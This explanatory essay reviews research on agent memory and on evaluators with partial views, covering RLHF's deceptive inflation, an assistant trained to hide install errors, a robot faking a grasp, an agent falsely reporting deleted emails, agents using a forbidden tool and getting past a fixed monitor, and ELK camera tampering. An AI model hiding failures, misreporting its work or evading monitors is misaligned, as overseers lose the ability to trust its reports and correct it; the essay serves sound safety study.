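*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long desktop tasks, evaluates the strongest models in any of these tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents scored lowest on tasks that required them to infer a hidden state, keep track of many items, resolve conflicting information or deal with a changing environment. Those tasks also require clicking and planning, so the scores don't measure belief tracking alone. Newer models have since appeared, so the results are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to how often today's agents fail at them.

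### When a note turns a guess into a fact

A summary can do damage that a transcript cannot. Suppose an online service is either dead or just busy at times, and an agent starts by giving "dead" a probability of 0.2. A dead service always times out, and a busy one times out 30 per cent of the time. After two timeouts,

Pr(dead) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3²) = 0.2 / 0.272 ≈ 0.735.

The agent now writes "the service is dead" in its notes and deletes the transcript. Later, a status page lists the service as working. The page shows this 90 per cent of the time when the service works, and 20 per cent of the time when it is dead. An agent that had kept its probability would revise it to

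(0.735 × 0.2) / (0.735 × 0.2 + 0.265 × 0.9) ≈ 0.38,

and would now think that the service probably works. An agent that treats its note as certain starts from 1, and Bayes' rule then leaves it at 1.

The agent with the note may never look at the status page anyway. A third attempt would have succeeded with probability 0.265 × 0.7, or about 19 per cent, and one success would have settled the question. But the agent has no reason to try, so it never gets the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-reinforcing error and gives a similar example.

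Recording the evidence ("two timeouts, no successes") instead of the conclusion ("the service is dead") would have avoided this, even without a probability in the note. It is about as short and loses nothing, because the belief here depends only on those two counts.

Liao and colleagues' system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions about the same thing, each with a score p. When new evidence supports a conclusion, a language model rates its strength Δ between 0 and 1, and the score becomes

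p ← 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. Evidence for a competing conclusion resets the score to 0.25. When the agent looks something up, it receives the rival conclusions and their scores together.

These scores are not Bayesian probabilities, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. New conclusions start with scores between 0.7 and 0.9. If the first timeout gives "dead" a score of 0.7 and the second has a strength of 0.7, the score rises to 0.91, although the correct probability is 0.735. The formula ignores how often a busy service would also time out. The reset is just as crude, since one contrary report has the same effect after two timeouts as after twenty.

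BeliefMem still did well on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Qwen3-Next-80B succeeded 59.9 per cent of the time with BeliefMem, 54.0 per cent with the best rival memory and 22.4 per cent with no memory. On questions about long conversations, GPT-4o-mini scored 42.4 with BeliefMem. The rival Mem0 scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it, but its developers reported 41.0, so BeliefMem's lead may be small.

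Keeping only the most likely conclusion for each item reduced success on ALFWorld to 28.7 per cent. Keeping all the conclusions but hiding their scores gave 51.8 per cent, which suggests that seeing the alternatives matters more than seeing the scores. The fall to 28.7 per cent probably exaggerates the benefit of keeping alternatives, though, because several rival memory systems that store single conclusions did much better.

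Liao and colleagues built the memory for ALFWorld from expert demonstrations before the test began, so the scores also provide little evidence about how well it revises a mistaken belief. They tested revision separately by planting 102 wrong conclusions and then supplying a random mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of these conclusions as a memory that stored one conclusion at a time.

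Other agents rely on the language model to maintain the whole belief. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) rewrites a probability and a summary of the evidence at every step. The paper acknowledges that this only resembles Bayesian updating, since nothing in the system calculates how likely the evidence was under each possibility.

### Adding, rewriting and deleting

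A memory can also lose facts that the agent was sure of. Many agents keep one block of notes and rewrite it at every step, so a fact survives only if every rewrite preserves it. If each rewrite has a 95 per cent chance of preserving a fact, the fact has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 steps.

AMBER removes this risk by never rewriting its notes. At each step, the model reads the task, the current page and all its earlier notes, chooses an action, and writes a new note. The software adds the note to the end of the list and discards the page. Savadikar and colleagues trained the model to act and write notes together, rewarding it only for completing the task. They compared it with a model trained to rewrite its notes, using tasks on copies of real websites.

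| Share of tasks completed | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, no extra training | 34.2% | 45.4% |
| AMBER's notes, no extra training | 21.8% | 35.8% |
| Rewritten notes, trained | 32.8% | 46.8% |
| AMBER's notes, trained | 36.9% | 48.8% |

The untrained models did much worse with their own notes than with the full transcript, so they lacked the skill to choose what to write down. Training closed this gap, but nobody trained a model on the full transcript, so the table doesn't show that notes are better than the transcript. Notes do make the input much shorter. At step 30, the whole input was about 7,400 tokens with notes, compared with 90,000 with the full transcript. Rewritten notes were shorter still, at 4,000.

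In one task, the agent had to name the reviewers who praised a product's resistance to fingerprints. The two relevant reviews were never on the screen together. The rewriting agent noted the first name, lost it when it added the second, and answered with only the second. It also lost error messages when it rewrote its notes. Two steps after the website rejected an action, the notes still contained the message in only 26 per cent of runs. The rewriting agent repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for AMBER.

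Rewriting can work, since better training examples raised the smaller model's score with rewritten notes from 32.8 to 35.6 per cent. Adding notes is easier to learn because the software keeps them. For the larger model, the two-point advantage is within the variation between runs.

An append-only memory keeps wrong and outdated notes. If a mug moves from the table to the cupboard, both locations stay in the list, and the model has to work out which is current. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) instead uses a knowledge graph, a set of short facts such as (mug, in, cupboard). After each step, a language model adds new facts and deletes those that no longer hold. The agent then receives only the facts relevant to its task.

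With GPT-5, the full system completed 93.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78.2 per cent for ReAct. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 63.3 and 38.7 per cent. But the system also checks its actions and plans ahead, so these gains don't all come from the graph. To isolate the graph's effect, Xu and Fekri had GPT-5 judge whether proposed actions suited the task, showing it the past steps in three forms. The table gives the number of wrong judgements.

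| Form of the past | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 57 | 87 | 95 |
| Summary by the model | 52 | 89 | 89 |
| Knowledge graph | 42 | 61 | 77 |

The graph comes from the same observations as the history, so it can't contain more evidence about the world. It led to 19 to 30 per cent fewer errors than the history because GPT-5 made better use of it. But the graph can't record uncertainty. If the agent misreads a page once, a false fact can replace a true one, and the graph keeps no record that the two conflicted, whereas AMBER would still have both notes.

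Retrieving old lines by relevance is a common way to keep a long log manageable, but it has trouble with facts that change. Suppose a service's permission has changed m times and the memory passes on b of those lines, which it chose without regard to their order. Guo and Guo proved that even a perfect reader then has an average error of at least

½ − b/(m − 1)

on pairs of logs that differ only in the order of the last two changes. With 33 changes and four lines, that is 37.5 per cent. A cancelled permission is just as relevant to the question as the one now in force, so a relevance score can't tell them apart. Keeping the last event that took effect for each item avoids the problem entirely.

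Language models turned out to be poor at keeping such a record themselves. Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B keep a record of current permissions and rewrite it every 16 events. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. The record used only 171 of the 256 tokens allowed on average, so space was not the problem, but the service the model was asked about appeared in just 8 of 80 final records. The model had dropped entries it classified as inactive. Yet when it read the log one line at a time, it interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly. Guo and Guo therefore had the model interpret each line and an ordinary program update the record. With that record, the same model answered 80 per cent of questions correctly after 256 events. The program needs the rules for how permissions change, which a web agent on an unfamiliar site would first have to learn.

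## What if the judge sees only part of the behaviour?

An evaluator can also have a partial view, and an agent trained on its verdicts learns to do well in that view. In an early case, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people picked the better of two short video clips, and an algorithm inferred a reward from many such choices. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

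A flat picture doesn't show depth, so a real grasp and a fake one looked the same to the evaluators, who approved both equally. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge distance.

### Learning a reward from appearances

Companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means inferring a reward from people's choices and then training an agent on it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF produces when the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

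Let τ be a run, meaning the full sequence of states, and let G(τ) be its true return. The evaluator sees only O(τ), such as a log file, and forms a belief b(τ′ | O(τ)) about which run produced it. To the evaluator, the run then looks as if it is worth

G_obs(τ) = Σ b(τ′ | O(τ)) G(τ′), summed over all runs τ′.

The evaluator prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[G_obs(τ₁) − G_obs(τ₂)])),

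where a larger β means a more reliable choice of whichever run looks better. Standard RLHF assumes the same formula with G in place of G_obs. Given enough comparisons it recovers a return function, up to a constant, but the function it recovers is G_obs. The agent then learns to maximise V_obs(π) = E[G_obs(τ)], which is how good its behaviour looks on average, instead of the true value V(π) = E[G(τ)].

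The two would agree if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, but such an evaluator could work out the policy's value without watching the agent.

### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software. It has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failure subtracts 6 instead, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

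The evaluator reads only the log, which always reports a success. A log that doesn't mention CUDA has two explanations. Either the assistant stopped after the driver, for a return of 1, or an installation failed silently, for a return of −5. If the evaluator gives the silent failure a probability of q, the log looks as if it is worth

−5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 − 6q.

Suppose that installations succeed half the time and q = 0.5, so the judge values a silent log at −2. Installing with errors shown is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5, and the judge values it correctly. Installing with errors hidden is worth only ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0, but the judge values it at ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors.

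The evaluator scores a reported failure at −4 and a silent log at 1 − 6q, where q is the probability it assigns to a silent log hiding a failure. The assistant therefore scores higher by hiding a failure whenever q is below 5/6, so even an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure behind half of all silent logs rewards hiding. Once the assistant has learned to hide errors, every silent log comes from a hidden failure and the correct q is 1, but in this model the evaluator's belief doesn't change with the assistant's policy.

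More suspicion doesn't solve the problem, however. The last two columns of the table show what happens when installations succeed only one time in ten and q = 0.9.

| After the driver, the assistant | True value (q = 0.5) | Looks like | True value (q = 0.9) | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| installs, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

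Stopping is now the best choice, but it leaves an empty log, which looks very bad to the judge. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each run. The overestimation error is how much better the run looks than it is, and the underestimation error is how much worse:

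E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ)).

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are their averages over the runs of a policy π. Compared with a reference policy, π shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher V_obs. It shows overjustification if it has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower V, meaning that it gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but achieves less true value. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Hiding errors in the first case raises Ē⁺ from 0 to 1.5. Installing openly in the second case lowers Ē⁻ from 5.4 to 0 and the true value from 1 to −2.5.

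Their theorem compares a policy that is truly optimal, but doesn't look optimal, with one that looks optimal but isn't. The second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof needs only the definitions. For any policy,

V_obs(π) − V(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher V_obs and a lower V than the truly optimal policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must then be larger too, so Ē⁺ is higher or Ē⁻ is lower. If Ē⁺ is higher, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because its V_obs is also higher. If Ē⁻ is lower, the policy shows overjustification, because its V is also lower.

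The theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observations, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that the evaluator chooses by the formula above. Real people don't choose that way, but Lang and colleagues regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The theorem doesn't bound the loss, which may be tiny. In the first installation case, the loss is half a point out of 3.5.

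### Modelling what the evaluator could see

The problem is partly that standard RLHF models the evaluator incorrectly. If the learner knew the evaluator's belief b about what happened, it could look for a reward whose expected return under b explains the evaluator's choices. It would then treat approval of a silent log as approval of what the evaluator thought had happened.

This may still not determine the true reward. Suppose someone adds a function G′ to the true return, and G′ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation o:

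Σ b(τ | o) G′(τ) = 0.

Adding G′ changes none of the judge's choices, so no amount of feedback can reveal whether it is there. Lang and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant, feedback leaves undetermined exactly those functions like G′ that some reward on states could produce.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. If we add 100 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtract 100 from the reward for success with errors shown, the average reward for that log stays the same, so the evaluator's choices don't change. But an agent trained on the new reward would always suppress errors.

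In a second example, the feedback is enough for the learner to work out the returns. The package is now NumPy, and the default log is silent when the installation succeeds, so a silent log means that the assistant either installed NumPy or skipped it. The assistant can turn on a long log that proves success, but the evaluator would rather not see one. The same rewards appear in several runs with unambiguous logs, and comparing those runs determines the return for skipping NumPy. The return the evaluator assigns to a silent log is an average of that return and the return for a quiet success, so the learner can solve for the return for a quiet success.

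Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator whose choice probabilities the learner received exactly.

| Example | Best policy | Standard RLHF | Learner that knows the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, q = 0.5 | install, errors shown | install, errors hidden | install, errors hidden |
| CUDA, q = 0.9 | stop | install, errors shown | stop |
| NumPy, trusting evaluator | install quietly | skip it | install quietly |
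| NumPy, suspicious evaluator | install quietly | install with a long log | install quietly |

Knowing the belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases. The researchers attribute the CUDA success to luck, because the feedback there also left the reward undetermined. The worlds have only a handful of states, so the experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether the remedy would work with people.

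The main obstacle is that nobody knows b for a real person. If the feedback determines the return, a small error in b causes only a small error in the inferred return. But people don't hold probabilities over whole sequences of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes the evaluator as judging features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. If the evaluator approved of the fake grasp because they believed it was real, the learner should attribute the approval to grasping, not to the position of the hand.

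They also show that the learner does not need the exact belief model. A substitute works if it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, but the work is theoretical and the suggestion is preliminary.

### Agents rewarded for the final answer

The same gap exists when an evaluator sees only the result of a language-model agent's many steps. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) defines false reports of success in terms of the user's limited view of the run. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted no emails but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. These cases show that an agent's report can mislead, but not that training on partial views caused the false reports.

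*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training directly. The agents were small language models that answered questions by searching for information, and could also use a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. Training rewarded only the final answer. The researchers then continued training the models that had learned to use the tool, but added a monitor, a second model that read the whole run and accused the agent of misconduct. A third model checked each accusation, and the agent lost reward if the accusation held up.

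| Use of the forbidden tool | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Reward for the answer only | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Added penalty, fixed monitor | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| Added penalty, monitor also trained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that rewarding the visible result can create behaviour that the model rarely showed before. However, the models concealed this behaviour in only 5 to 15 per cent of cases, by passing off the forbidden answers as ordinary search results.

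The other two tasks don't show the same rise. On a simulated shopping site, the models used restricted tools less often after training than before. In role-play, where the agent has a bad motive or a past mistake to admit, training for approval raised one model's rate of deception from 88 to 93 per cent but lowered the rate for the other two. Li and colleagues write that such training brought deception to nearly 100 per cent in all tasks, but their role-play results contradict this.

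The monitor worked best when it kept learning. Against a fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply as the agent found wording that got past it. With the trained monitor, Qwen3-8B answered 47 per cent of questions correctly without the forbidden tool, compared with 33 per cent before training. A weaker 3-billion-parameter monitor did just as well.

The checks on the monitor also mattered. One is a simple program that confirms that the passages the monitor quotes appear in the record. Without it, the checking model approved about half of the unfounded accusations, and the agent went back to using the tool almost every time.

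### Showing the judge more

Letting the judge read the whole run gives it information it lacked, as the white lines did in the grasping scene. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how much this helps when the judge is a language model. The test used a simulated support desk where the agent must check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. A program produced 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step of a correct run. In 200 of these, the final reply to the customer stayed the same. The judge also received 100 correct runs, including the originals of most of the faulty ones.

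A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 per cent of those 200 faults, depending on their type. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, because the text it read was identical and it couldn't tell them apart. An evaluator who reported only the share of faults caught would have wrongly implied that the judge could detect them.

When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions mattered as well as the access. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the difference between its flag rates on these faults and on the correct versions was 69 percentage points instead of 100.

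More access didn't help every judge or help with every fault. A different model with 8 billion parameters saw the same steps but misread them, flagging every correct run as faulty. The 14-billion-parameter judge missed most invented promises in the reply. It always caught one of the four sentences that the program inserted, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. The faults were planted, and real agents make a different mixture of mistakes.

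An evaluator can also check the outcome instead of the account of it, for example by looking in the database for the refund. This would catch a wrong refund even if the reply read well. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses such checks on a small set of runs to improve the instructions for a judge that will work without those checks. But in 175 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the customer got the right refund or referral despite the fault. An outcome check would pass the agent that skipped the eligibility check and happened to be right. The check an evaluator needs depends on whether the reward is for the result alone or also for how the agent got there.

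Full records take time to read, and Lang and colleagues point to work on combining a few full evaluations with many quicker partial ones. Even a full record ends when the interaction does, so it doesn't show what happens afterwards. A user may approve of an answer because they mispredict its later effects, which *RLHS* (2025) treats as a separate problem.

### When only the agent knows

Sometimes the agent has the missing fact, but no record or sensor available to the evaluator contains it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery, predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video people like. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

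People watching the video can't tell that the camera has been tampered with. But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the system must have represented the tampering in some way. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the system to report what it knows in such cases.

The obvious method is to train a reporter, an added part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". People supply the correct answers in simple situations they fully understand, and hope that its answers stay honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator turns the system's knowledge into an answer, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. As long as people label every training example correctly, both give the same answers in training and get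 the same score. After undetectable tampering, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

Labelling mistakes favour the wrong reporter. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples because the video misled them, the direct translator matches 990 labels and a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But they object to relying on cameras, because a system that can make sufficiently complex plans may still find one that fools every sensor. They also think it is dangerous to be in a race to add sensors faster than one's own system can find ways around them.

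Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer. Their theorems cover agents that do as well as possible on the training objective, even when conditions change. If the agent can learn to predict mistakes that the evaluator makes in training, every such agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may produce either an honest agent or a simulator.

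One of their examples is an agent that learns to say whether code is correct. Even if an engineer labels every training example correctly, the agent could have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. The labels therefore don't determine what the agent will say about a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that success isn't guaranteed, but success is still possible. It also applies only to training that doesn't favour one agent over another when they perform equally well, so it doesn't cover a method that favours the direct translator for some other reason, for example by examining the network's internal activations. Both theorems assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the difficulty of translating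 between different descriptions.

One proposal given an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so training can reward reporters whose answers differ. But differing answers aren't necessarily honest, since a reporter that said "stolen" when the diamond was safe and "safe" when it was stolen would also be rewarded.

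*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model on verdicts from evaluators of varying quality, and tells it how good the evaluator was each time. In use, the model has to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. None of the training verdicts came from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. It might extrapolate to the truth, or to the verdict of a very careful person who still sees only the video.
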